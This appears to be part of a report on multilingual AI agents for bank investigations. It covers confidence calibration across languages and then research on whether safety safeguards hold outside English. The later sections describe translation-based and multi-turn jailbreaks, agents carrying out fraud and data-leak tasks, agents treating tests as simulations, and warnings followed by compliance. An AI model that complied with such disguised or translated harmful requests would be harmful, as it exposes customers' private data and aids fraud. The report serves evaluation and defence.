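Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. Take 100 answers from an invented agent:

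| Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 points. The agent's average confidence is 76% and its accuracy is 73%, so it looks overconfident by only three points, because its overconfidence in its surest answers is partly canceled by its underconfidence in its least sure ones. The ECE counts both errors in full but doesn't show their direction, so a bank needs both the ECE and the average gap. The ECE also depends on the number of bins. *LoHoSearch* (2026), a test of search agents, uses five, and other studies use 10 or 15, so small differences between studies mean little.

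A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence is useful. If the agent had given every answer 73% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but the bank could not use those scores to decide which answers to check. A separate measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 50% and perfect sorting scores 100%.

### Probabilities, agreement and statements

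A confidence figure can come from three places:

- *Probabilities.* A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. If a question has four options, a tester can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Many commercial models do not reveal them.
- *Agreement.* The tester asks the same question several times. If eight out of ten answers agree, the confidence is 80%. This works with any model but costs ten times as much.
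- *Statements.* The model gives a percentage or uses a word such as "probably". This is cheap, and it is usually all that the reader of an agent's report sees.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared these three kinds of confidence in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. Probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement and then hedged wording. The worst calibrated were stated percentages, which tended to be multiples of five.

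Probabilities lost their advantage when the questions were open-ended. In a smaller check on models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the average probability of the words in an answer had an ECE of 54%, compared with 49% for hedged wording, and both are very poor. Terranova and colleagues explain that these probabilities partly reflect how fluent the text is. An agent's report is also free text, so a bank cannot assume that the good multiple-choice results will apply to it.

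English had the best calibration of the seven languages, although its advantage over French was not statistically significant. Calibration still varied with language after the team controlled for accuracy.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found worse calibration outside English in seven of eight model families with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Llama 3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in 14 other languages. Qwen3, trained on 119 languages, had a smaller gap, with 12.1% in English and 13.7% in the others. The exception, Olmo 3, was poorly calibrated in all the languages tested.

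Outside English, Llama 3 was less confident than its accuracy justified, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in every language, including English. Subtracting a fixed amount from all non-English confidence scores would therefore make some models' scores less reliable.

Part of Llama 3's problem seems to arise late in its processing. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and testers normally read probabilities from the last one. For most languages other than English, slightly earlier layers gave better-calibrated probabilities. Combining suitable layers for each language cut Llama 3's average ECE from 22.4% to 6.0%. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a bank could use it only with an open model.

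### Twenty-five decision models

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested larger and newer models. A decision model is a language model trained further to choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each. Other software then acts on those probabilities, for example by accepting an answer or passing it to a person.

The team ran 25 of the 27 highest-ranked open models on the Decision Index, a leaderboard whose public tests are all in English. The models have 26 to 57 billion parameters, and nearly all are built on Google's Gemma 4 or Alibaba's Qwen3.8 or Qwen3.5. The models answered questions in 14 languages, including Chinese, Vietnamese, Malay, Indonesian and Tamil. To compare languages fairly, the team used 1,880 English questions and 23,746 versions of them in the other 13 languages.

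Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. In English, average confidence was 0.4 points above accuracy, so most of the overconfidence in other languages was not present in English. Overconfidence was greater than in English in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language.

The losses depended heavily on the task:

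| Task | Accuracy in English | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one statement follows from another (XNLI) | 91.1% | −9.8 | −4.0 |
| Subject knowledge (MMLU) | 91.7% | −8.3 | −4.1 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 98.8% | −4.7 | −3.0 |
| Judging whether a passage is relevant to a question | 96.6% | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Identifying the topic of a text | 89.3% | −0.1 | 0.0 |

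The models could still tell what a foreign text was about but were worse at judging what followed from it, and investigators need both. An agent may recognize that the Xiamen firm's filing is about share ownership and still misjudge whether the footnote means that Lin Meihua controls Harbour Lotus. Its confidence would probably fall too little to warn the analyst.

Leaderboard rank only moderately predicted results across the 14 languages. Jeffan-31B-1710, ranked 17th, had the highest accuracy, the lowest ECE and the smallest average loss outside English. The top-ranked model, karpo-decision-31B, came second in accuracy, but its overconfidence grew by 2.4 points outside English.

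The underlying model mattered most in the weaker languages. Decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points in Tamil, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. In Chinese, Vietnamese and Malay, the averages for the underlying models were within about a point of one another.

Du and colleagues also trained their own decision models in 81 runs. Training improved calibration more easily than it reduced the accuracy gap. Replacing up to 8,000 of the 24,000 English training examples with Vietnamese or Malay ones narrowed that language's gap by at most 2.3 points. A bank is therefore unlikely to close the gap by adding a few thousand examples of its own.

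### A threshold set in English

For each model, the team found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right. About 85% of English answers met the threshold. The team then applied the same thresholds to answers in the other languages. The table shows how many wrong answers a bank would get in every 1,000 it accepted, averaged over the 25 models.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Errors per 1,000 accepted answers | 95% confidence interval |
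|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 50 | – |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 62 | 56–68 |
| Indonesian | −2.3 | −0.8 | 66 | 60–73 |
| Vietnamese | −2.6 | −1.4 | 67 | 59–76 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 69 | 62–77 |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 100 | 88–111 |

A bank that planned for 50 errors would get 69 in Chinese, 67 in Vietnamese and 62 in Malay. In Tamil, it would get twice as many as planned. The extra errors are hard to catch because they are all in answers no one reviews. The confidence intervals for Malay, Vietnamese and Chinese overlap, so their order in the table is uncertain, but all three are clearly above 50.

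For Chinese, 19 extra errors in 1,000 may be tolerable if the answers are used only to sort documents into categories, but they are harder to accept if the answers are used to clear customers. A threshold can also be too strict in another language, as when Qwen2.5-7B rejected most true matches between names in Devanagari.

### Malay and the effect of translation

The result for Malay is surprisingly good, since Malay has much less text on the web than Chinese. Its similarity to Indonesian and its Latin letters may help. The Malay test was also easier in one respect, because a language model translated much of it.

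In the comparison, 64% of the non-English questions were translated by humans or originally written in the language being tested. Another 15% were already machine-translated in the original datasets, and Du and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra translate the remaining 21% because no version existed in those languages. They do not give a separate share for Malay, but their lists of datasets imply that GPT-6 Astra translated at least 7 of the 18 Malay tasks. These include XNLI, the task with the largest losses, which had human translations in Chinese and Vietnamese.

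Accuracy was 4.1 points lower than in English on the human translations and only 0.6 points lower on GPT-6 Astra's. Those figures cover different tasks and languages, so the team also ran a direct comparison. All 25 models answered the same questions in English, in a human translation and in GPT-6 Astra's translation, with 100 questions for each test and language. The figures are average accuracy:

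| Test and language | English | Human translation | GPT-6 Astra's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, Chinese | 98.8% | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| Belebele, Vietnamese | 98.8% | 93.8% | 98.6% |
| Belebele, Malay | 98.8% | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| XNLI, Chinese | 91.2% | 81.5% | 87.1% |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 91.2% | 76.8% | 86.2% |

The models did better on GPT-6 Astra's translations than on the human ones in all 23 combinations of test and language, and 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On the Vietnamese XNLI questions, accuracy was 14.4 points below English with the human translation and 5.0 points below with the machine translation. Overconfidence was 8.2 points with the human translation and 2.4 points with the machine translation. A bank that tested a model only on machine-translated questions could therefore conclude that its English threshold was nearly safe in Vietnamese.

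In Malay, the loss on Belebele was 4.4 points with the human translation and 0.2 with the machine translation. The loss with the human translation was about three times the Chinese loss on the same questions, also translated by humans. Across all the questions, including local exams and other material without an English version, Malay also had a higher ECE (9.2%) than Chinese or Vietnamese (both 7.9%). That comparison is weaker evidence because the Malay questions may have been harder. Together, these results are still a good reason not to treat Malay as the safest of the three languages.

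Du and colleagues think machine translations are easier because they stay close to the English wording, and conclude that their headline figures understate the loss. This is plausible, but human translators also make mistakes. If a translator changes the meaning of a sentence, the official answer may no longer be right, and the model may lose a point it deserved. Human translations could therefore overstate the loss. No native speaker reviewed GPT-6 Astra's translations either, so the experiment can't show how much each explanation contributes.

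The choice of translator also affects how to interpret OmnilingualGAIA2 and XBCP, because language models translated their material. If the translations stayed close to English, these benchmarks may be easier than real foreign-language work, except where translation defects made a task harder. A court judgment from Kuala Lumpur is an original document, so a bank should test its system on documents that people wrote in Malay.

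### Resetting the threshold

A bank can set a separate threshold for each language, using questions whose right answers it knows. In the decision-model study, the English threshold gave an average accuracy of 92.6% in the other languages. Setting a new threshold with 50 labelled questions in each language raised this to 93.7%. The average reached 94.7% with 200 questions and 94.9% with 500, almost exactly the target.

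Two hundred questions may be enough, but 50 are too few. If about 40 of the 50 answers meet the threshold, one extra error changes the measured accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Someone who reads the language also has to determine the right answers, which takes much longer for corporate filings than for multiple-choice questions.

Restoring 95% accuracy requires a higher confidence threshold, so fewer answers clear it and more need review. The extra review takes more work than labelling the questions. Average coverage, the share of answers that clear the threshold, fell from 85% in English to 73% in the other languages. It was 79% in Malay, 74% in Vietnamese, 72% in Chinese and 60% in Tamil.

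Of every 1,000 Chinese answers, the bank would accept 720, about 36 of them wrong, and send 280 to a reviewer who reads Chinese. With the same questions in English, it would send only 163 for review. Coverage falls this far because confidence is also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in Chinese, with an AUROC of 85.1% compared with 87.8% in English. A higher threshold therefore rejects many right answers along with the wrong ones.

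Another method, temperature scaling, adjusts the probabilities instead of the threshold. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If T is greater than 1, the probabilities move closer together and the model becomes less confident, but its preferred answer stays the same. With T chosen separately for each language from 500 labelled questions, the average ECE fell from 4.1% to 2.9%. (These values are lower than the 7.9% and 9.2% above because the team pooled all tasks before calculating them.)

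A temperature chosen on English questions overcorrected and left the models 2.1 points underconfident in the other languages. For the two decision models built on Qwen3.5, temperature scaling raised the expected calibration error from 4.8% to 8.9%, even when it was fitted on 500 questions in the language being tested. A bank should therefore check any adjustment on questions it did not use to fit that adjustment.

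Organisations that can review only a fixed number of answers might choose the least confident ones. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested a similar arrangement in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, with a larger model as the reviewer. When they ranked answers from all four languages together, the share sent for review differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. Giving each language the same quota removed the difference and barely changed overall accuracy.

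Checking a larger share of answers in one language is reasonable if the model makes more errors in that language. On one set of knowledge questions, however, low confidence was almost no better than chance at identifying the mistakes that the larger model would correct. The models in this study had only 1 to 4 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better. But a bank that uses low confidence to choose which answers to review should also check a random sample of the rest.

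### Confident words and how people read them

A reporter or analyst is more likely to see "the owner is almost certainly Lin Meihua" than a probability. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou examined how often answers worded this way are wrong and whether people rely on them. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 MMLU questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and asked them to express their certainty in words. Fluent speakers of each language rated the strength of GPT-4o's phrases.

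When GPT-4o expressed strong confidence, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. The rates for French, German and Japanese were between 15% and 16%. GPT-4o used strong wording in 80% of its Mandarin answers, compared with 42% in English. A phrase like "it is definitely B" is therefore less informative in Mandarin, because the model uses such wording for most answers.

Some of the difference may come from the test itself. The Mandarin questions were unchecked machine translations, and the three people who rated the Mandarin phrases agreed with each other less than raters in other languages did. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may express confidence differently.

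For the reliance experiment, the team recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

| Language | GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | People who relied on confident wording |
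|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 66% |
| French | 16% | 55% |
| German | 15% | 62% |
| Japanese | 15% | 79% |
| Mandarin | 18% | Not tested |

French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones. The German speakers relied less on confident wording in German than in English. The Japanese speakers relied more on the AI in Japanese at every level of confidence, even when it hedged. Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedging is so common in Japanese that readers take less notice of it. They left Mandarin out of this part of the study because the models produced too few weak expressions to test.

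Terranova and colleagues did include Chinese readers, but asked them a different question. In each of the seven languages, seven to ten people read 80 short answers and gave a lowest and highest estimate of how likely the AI seemed to think it was right. The average range was 39% to 61% for English, 41% to 66% for Chinese, 34% to 60% for Japanese, 39% to 68% for Hindi and 47% to 69% for Italian. French and German ranges were close to the English one.

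English and Chinese readers did not differ significantly on phrases that expressed low or moderate confidence. Italian and Hindi readers assigned higher confidence to the phrases that expressed the most doubt than readers of other languages did, and Japanese readers assigned lower confidence to the most confident phrases. GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language, so the Italian phrases may have been stronger than those in other languages. The small number of readers also makes these results less certain.

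Japanese readers saw less confidence in strong phrases but were more willing to rely on them. These findings are compatible, because a reader can notice that an answer expresses modest confidence and still decide to rely on it.

Neither study included Malay or Vietnamese readers or tested an English report based on foreign-language documents, which is what the Harbour Lotus analyst would read. The report would be in the analyst's own language, but claims marked "almost certainly" may be correct less often than in a report based on English sources. The report may also contain no hedges at all. Rathi and colleagues note that models rarely add them unless asked, and that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones.

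### From short questions to long investigations

Most of these results come from short questions, many with a fixed list of answers. The finding that Hùng controls Harbour Lotus, by contrast, depends on several judgements all being right, including the meaning of 代持, the match between two names and the identity of an address. If three independent judgements are each 90% likely to be right, the whole finding is only 73% likely to be. An agent that reports 90% for the whole finding is overconfident even if its confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated.

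Agents on long tasks tend to be overconfident. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through their tasks reported an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still 34 points above the success rate. The expected calibration error (ECE) was also 34 points, which means that underconfidence in some bins did not offset overconfidence in others.

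*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same problem with three ways of asking agents for their confidence. It attributes the problem to agents' tendency to justify an action they have already chosen rather than criticise it. The scores still helped to rank answers by reliability. A bank could therefore use them to decide which reports to review first, but should not read "90%" as a nine-in-ten chance of being correct without checking the scores against past results.

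Training may make an agent's stated confidence more reliable. *DualStake* (2026) describes a method that asks a research agent for its confidence after each search and at the end. During training, higher confidence brings a larger reward if the answer is right and a larger penalty if it is wrong. According to *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), most earlier methods trained models to judge single answers, so they did not teach an agent to predict whether a long task would succeed.

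XBCP's results suggest that foreign-language evidence makes the problem worse for agents too, since DeepSeek's calibration error rose when the evidence was not in English. An agent that never finds the Chinese filing won't see the footnote that casts doubt on Lin Meihua being the real owner. It could report her name with high confidence because everything it did find was consistent.

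## Whether safeguards hold when requests are not in English

Even an accurate, well-calibrated agent can help the wrong person, so developers train models to refuse requests for help with crime or for other people's private data. Most of the training examples for this are in English. In 2023, researchers found that chatbots were much easier to jailbreak in languages with little training text. Tests of newer models have found smaller and less consistent differences between languages, but the agents tested carried out many harmful requests in every language, including English.

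The bank's agent in the Harbour Lotus inquiry may be able to open passports, account statements and internal notes. An employee with no business reason could ask it in Malay for Lin Meihua's home address. A customer could ask the bank's account-opening assistant in Vietnamese for help hiding who owns a company. Refusing too many requests is also a problem, because investigators have to ask about forged documents and hidden owners.

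### Why refusals may not carry over

A model learns to read a language such as Malay from the huge body of text in its initial training, and learns to refuse later, from a much smaller set of harmful requests paired with good responses. A refusal learned in English should carry over to Malay if the model represents a Malay request in nearly the same way as its English equivalent. If the two representations are only loosely similar, the model may understand the request well enough to help but not recognise it as harmful.

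When a model is poor at a language, it may misinterpret the request and write something useless, which most tests count as harmless. A low rate of harmful answers in such a language is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards work there. The risk may be greatest in languages that the model handles fairly well but in which it was trained on few refusals.

### What changed after 2023

The belief that safeguards are weaker in rare languages originated with two teams. Yong and colleagues found that translating harmful requests into languages with little web text worked about as well as much more elaborate jailbreaks. Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of 314 harmful prompts in English and other languages, including Chinese and Vietnamese. They also found that models gave harmful answers more often in languages with little training text, while the rate in languages with plenty of it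 was close to the rate in English.

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) repeated part of this work on seven later models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They sent 47 of the MultiJail prompts in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. They contrast these rates with the 83% that Deng's team measured for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili.

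That comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because the 83% seems to come from some of the tests by Deng's team that combined translated questions with a separate instruction meant to defeat the safeguards. Still, translation alone clearly no longer works well for getting past the safeguards. Every model gave the fewest harmful answers in English, but with only 47 prompts the differences between languages were not statistically significant.

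### Ten languages in conversation

A group of government AI institutes led by Singapore's ran the broadest official test of chat models. The other participants came from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The group tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Malay, Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results without revealing which model is which.

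The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise, and native speakers checked the machine translations. The full English set had 699 prompts in five categories:

- Jailbreaking (251 prompts), which included attempts to make the model ignore its instructions or reveal a password.
- Privacy (148), such as requests for someone's personal information.
- Non-violent crime (100), such as money laundering and tax evasion.
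- Violent crime (100).
- Violations of intellectual property (100).

Some prompts were harmless, to check that the models would still answer them. Human graders marked each response as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. On average across the languages, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The better model stayed above 80% in every language and the other above 60%. Rates in most languages were slightly lower than in English, and none was more than about 10 to 15 points lower.

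Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of these prompts. Intellectual property was the strongest category in most languages. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in other languages. One model scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best language, and the other scored about 14 points lower. A bank worried about leaks of customer data therefore can't assume that models are safer in English.

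When the English and non-English versions of a prompt got different verdicts, the responses themselves differed in more than 80% of cases. Graders in different countries may also have applied different standards, but this does not explain most of the variation.

### Malay, Mandarin and Cantonese

The Singapore graders found the safeguards generally weaker in Malay than in English. In several cases, a model gave a warning or even said it could not help, then did what the user had asked. It also tended to describe its actions in words that made them sound more innocent. Attempts to override the model's original instructions were notably successful in Malay. Sometimes, though, the Malay response was more cautious than the English one.

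Translation explains some of the difference. One English prompt used the word "forge" in a request about handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means to copy. This made the Malay request less obviously harmful, so a model that complied with it did not necessarily have weaker safeguards in Malay. The models also switched from Malay into Indonesian, English and occasionally Japanese.

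In Mandarin, 65% of one model's responses to the jailbreaking prompts and 67% of the other's were acceptable, so about a third of the attempts succeeded. Three of the sixteen types of attack worked more than half the time. The Australian graders found both models safer in English than in Mandarin. They also noticed that a model could object to one crime in a request and overlook another. In a scenario about a drug dealer seeking revenge on customers who hadn't paid, both models objected to the revenge but not to the drug dealing.

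Safeguards appeared to hold as well in Cantonese as in English, with about as many prompts going wrong only in Cantonese as only in English. But the Canadian team translated only the intellectual property prompts and some of the privacy prompts. It did not translate the jailbreaking prompts, which caused the most trouble elsewhere. A Hong Kong bank therefore could not rely on this result as evidence that safeguards hold equally well in Cantonese.

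### When a model grades the answers

The institutes also had a third model judge every response, and compared its verdicts with those of the human graders. The verdicts differed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They differed on no more than 5% in Malay, Cantonese, Kiswahili and English.

The judge's most common error was to accept a response because it began with a warning, even though it then gave harmful details. Both tested models sometimes answered this way in Mandarin and Malay. The judge's 10.6% error rate is about as large as the biggest differences between English and other languages in this exercise, so a test graded only by this judge could miss a real gap in Mandarin.

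The low disagreement in Malay is reassuring about the overall verdicts, but the graders found that the judge often missed invented facts. In one case, it also looked for an exact term and overlooked a response that described the same idea in other words.

### Agents asked to commit fraud or leak data

In a later exercise, the same network of institutes tested two AI agents, one using a large closed model and the other a smaller open one, both unnamed. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and the leakage of sensitive information, in English, Mandarin, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. The agents' tools were simulated, so no money or private data was at risk.

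The agents faced three kinds of task. In some, the user openly asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only by refusing outright. In others, the user's request was harmless, but material the agent read contained a malicious instruction. The rest were legitimate requests that an agent could easily handle badly, such as sending information to one of several people with the same name. The agent passed these if it did the task safely or asked for clarification.

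*International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports how often two agents passed tasks in nine languages. The agent with the larger model passed 46% on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The agent with the smaller model passed 23% on average, ranging from 14% to 35%. Together they passed about 40% of tasks in English, only about five points above their average across all nine languages. The larger model did better in English than in other languages, but the smaller one did not.

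The Mandarin results show how uneven the differences were. The figures are percentages of tasks passed.

| Kind of task | Larger model, English | Larger model, Mandarin | Smaller model, English | Smaller model, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, fraud | 56 | 38 | 44 | 28 |
| Harmful request, private data | 34 | 17 | 10 | 21 |
| Legitimate request, private data | 72 | 68 | 12 | 48 |

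Both agents refused fraud requests less often in Mandarin. On harmful requests for private data, the larger model also refused less often in Mandarin, but the smaller one refused more often. There were only about 29 of these private-data tasks, so refusal rates of 34% and 17% correspond to roughly ten and five refusals. With so few tasks and one run per language, these results are less reliable than the fraud results.

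The smaller model's 12% pass rate on legitimate English requests mostly reflects limited competence. It often stopped partway or failed to use a tool, which counted as a failed task. Overall pass rates therefore combine safety and competence in one number. Refusals of openly harmful requests are easier to interpret. Even the larger model did not refuse 44% of the fraud requests in English.

The clearest evidence that language can matter comes from Korean. Graders compared 239 pairs of results, each from the same agent doing the same task in English and Korean. The agent passed in English and failed in Korean in 50 pairs, while the reverse happened in nine. The Korean team noticed that agents were more likely to proceed without asking for clarification or confirmation in Korean than in English. In Telugu, both agents carried out a task they had refused in English, which involved fraud using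 a fake customer-service message.

### Why agents did worse than chatbots

The agents' pass rates were far lower than those in conversation. Neither agent's overall pass rate exceeded about 57% in any language, while even the weaker model in the conversation exercise gave acceptable responses more than 60% of the time in every language. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two exercises used different models and tasks. However, clumsy tool use cannot fully explain it, since the agents also failed to refuse many openly harmful requests.

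Seah and colleagues deliberately gave the agents few safeguards beyond the models' own training. Some agents noticed that their environment was simulated, and one carried out a harmful task while warning that such simulations should be used responsibly. Agents might be more careful with real customers' data, but an agent that had learned to treat suspicious requests as simulations could do so in a real bank too.

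Agents sometimes warned against a harmful task and then carried it out. Others began the task and refused only at the end, which is too late if the first step was to open a customer's file. A supervisor who reads only the final message would mistake the late refusal for a successful one.

Model judges were less reliable when grading agents than when grading chatbots. One judge disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of tasks on average, and the other on about 28%. In most languages the judges were too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans. On fraud tasks, the better judge disagreed with humans 12% of the time in English and 34% in Mandarin. On leakage tasks, the rates were 20% and 52%. Some of the Mandarin disagreement came from technical failures that stopped tasks before humans could grade them.

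### Users who keep trying

The institutes' agents received each request once. A dishonest employee could disguise the purpose, split the work into several requests and try again after a refusal. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that does this. They used it on 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways, in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. For each version, the attacker could try up to ten plans of up to ten messages each.

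In English, agents completed much more of the harmful tasks with repeated attempts than with a single request. On a 0-to-100 scale of task completion, the average score rose from 16.0 to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 35.1 to 72.7 for Qwen3-Next, and from 24.3 to 34.1 for GPT-5.1.

Changing the language had no such consistent effect. The team estimated a hazard ratio for each language, which compares the chance that the next plan succeeds in that language with the chance in English. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.5 means the next plan is about one and a half times as likely to succeed as in English. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals.

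| Language of the attack | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.84 to 1.29 | 0.73 to 1.38 | 0.76 to 1.20 |
| French | 1.04 to 1.64 | 0.84 to 1.53 | 0.95 to 1.44 |
| Ukrainian | 1.11 to 1.79 | 0.83 to 1.65 | 0.73 to 1.16 |
| Hindi | 0.94 to 1.58 | 0.98 to 1.95 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| Urdu | 1.18 to 2.08 | 0.79 to 1.47 | 0.80 to 1.35 |
| Telugu | 0.72 to 1.37 | 0.87 to 1.69 | 0.44 to 0.74 |

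Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, and Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu. The other 13 intervals, including all three for Chinese, include 1, which means no difference from English, but they are wide enough that moderate differences are still possible. For example, the next plan against GPT-5.1 could be anywhere from 27% less likely to 38% more likely to succeed in Chinese than in English.

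When Qwen3-Next failed to meet the attacker's goal in Telugu and Hindi, the cause was probably poor tool use rather than better safeguards. Talokar and colleagues found that the agent often took the harmful steps but handled the tools badly. In Telugu, its score for harmful steps completed was among its highest in any language.

The team also checked two other explanations for the lack of a consistent pattern. Each model's scores on harmless tasks differed by at most about eight points between languages, so lower ability in some languages is probably not hiding a greater willingness to do harm. Errors by the model judges are also unlikely to be the cause. Human checkers agreed with 98% of the refusals reported by the judge that looked for them, and the judge found 93% of the refusals that the checkers identified.

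### Poor translation protects some languages

Marx and Dunaiski also tested long conversations with chatbots that had no tools. They took 55 English conversations in which people had jailbroken a model and replayed the user's side in machine translation. Native speakers then corrected the opening message and continued the conversation, adapting to the model's replies. The figures are the average percentages of conversations that produced harmful content.

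| Language | Machine translation | Human testers | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 (no translation) | 88.1 | 15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 | 20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3 | 63.3 | 1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1 | 61.7 | 12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 | 12.3 |

With machine translation, the models gave harmful answers least often in isiXhosa and isiZulu, but they also gave more irrelevant and nonsensical ones. This suggests that the models often failed to understand the request, and supports the view that poor translation limits attacks. As the models get better at these languages, they may become easier to jailbreak in them unless their safeguards also improve.

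The gain from human testers is weaker evidence that translation quality matters. The English rate also rose by 15 points without any translation, so much of the increase probably came from people adapting to the replies. The sets of models also differed. Human testers used only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok, while the machine-translation rates seem to average all seven models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, but their results show only that it is one factor.

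### Reconciling the results

The results disagree partly because they come from different generations of models. The models in the 2023 results often answered a harmful question once someone had translated it, while most of the later models refused. The joint conversation exercise falls in between. It used two open models that lagged behind the best closed ones even at the time.

The kind of request probably also matters. The joint exercises mostly tested whether a model refuses an openly harmful request, which depends on recognising the harm in that language. The attacker in *Helpful to a Fault* hid its purpose. If a model cannot detect that purpose even in English, switching to Chinese gives the attacker little advantage. Both results could therefore be right if the language gap is wider for openly harmful requests than for disguised ones. Nobody has tested this directly by running both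 kinds of request on the same models.

Translation can skew the measured gap between English and other languages in either direction. A softened word such as *menyalin* ("to copy") makes safeguards look weaker in Malay, while a garbled request makes them look stronger in isiXhosa. The measured gap also depends on grading, because an answer that begins with a warning and ends with harmful advice counts as safe under one standard and unsafe under another.

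Evidence from newer models suggests that a large general weakness in Chinese is unlikely, although the unnamed agent with the larger model refused fraud requests less often in Mandarin. The best evidence for Malay comes from two older chat models and no agents. None of the three later studies tested Vietnamese.

### The newest models

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how the model responded to harmful requests in English, Mandarin, Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean and Russian. Without standing instructions, 94.7% of its responses did not help with the requested harm. With the standing instructions Anthropic uses in its chat product, the figure was 99.5%. Both tests excluded Anthropic's other production safeguards, such as real-time monitoring. When given harmless requests on sensitive subjects, the model refused none without the instructions and 0.34% with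 them.

These figures pool all seven languages. If each language had the same number of prompts and every failure had been in Mandarin, the model would have given harmful help in about 37% of Mandarin cases without the instructions and about 3% with them. The true Mandarin rates are almost certainly much lower. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless rate of 97.8% and minimal differences between the same seven languages, which do not include Malay or Vietnamese.

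A bank that connects an agent to Fable 5.1 directly does not get the chat product's instructions and would have to write its own. In many of the failures without those instructions, as in the joint exercises, the model refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details, especially on illegal drugs.

### Adding protection in other languages

Talokar and colleagues tested three ways of protecting Qwen3-Next against their attacker. One was a short safety instruction to the agent, and the other two were filters, which are separate models that block suspicious messages. The table shows how much each protection changed the agent's score.

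| Protection | Harmful tasks, English | Harmful tasks, Chinese | Harmful tasks, Telugu | Harmless tasks, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instruction | −38.9% | −38.2% | −36.7% | −5.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −12.5% | −12.0% | −2.4% | 0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 | −3.8% | −2.4% | 0% | −1.5% |

The safety instruction helped most and worked almost equally well in all three languages, though it slightly reduced performance on harmless tasks. Even with the instruction, Qwen3-Next still scored about 41 out of 100 on the harmful tasks in English. OpenAI's filter did about as well in Chinese as in English but gave almost no protection in Telugu, so a bank cannot assume that a filter tested in English will work in Malay.

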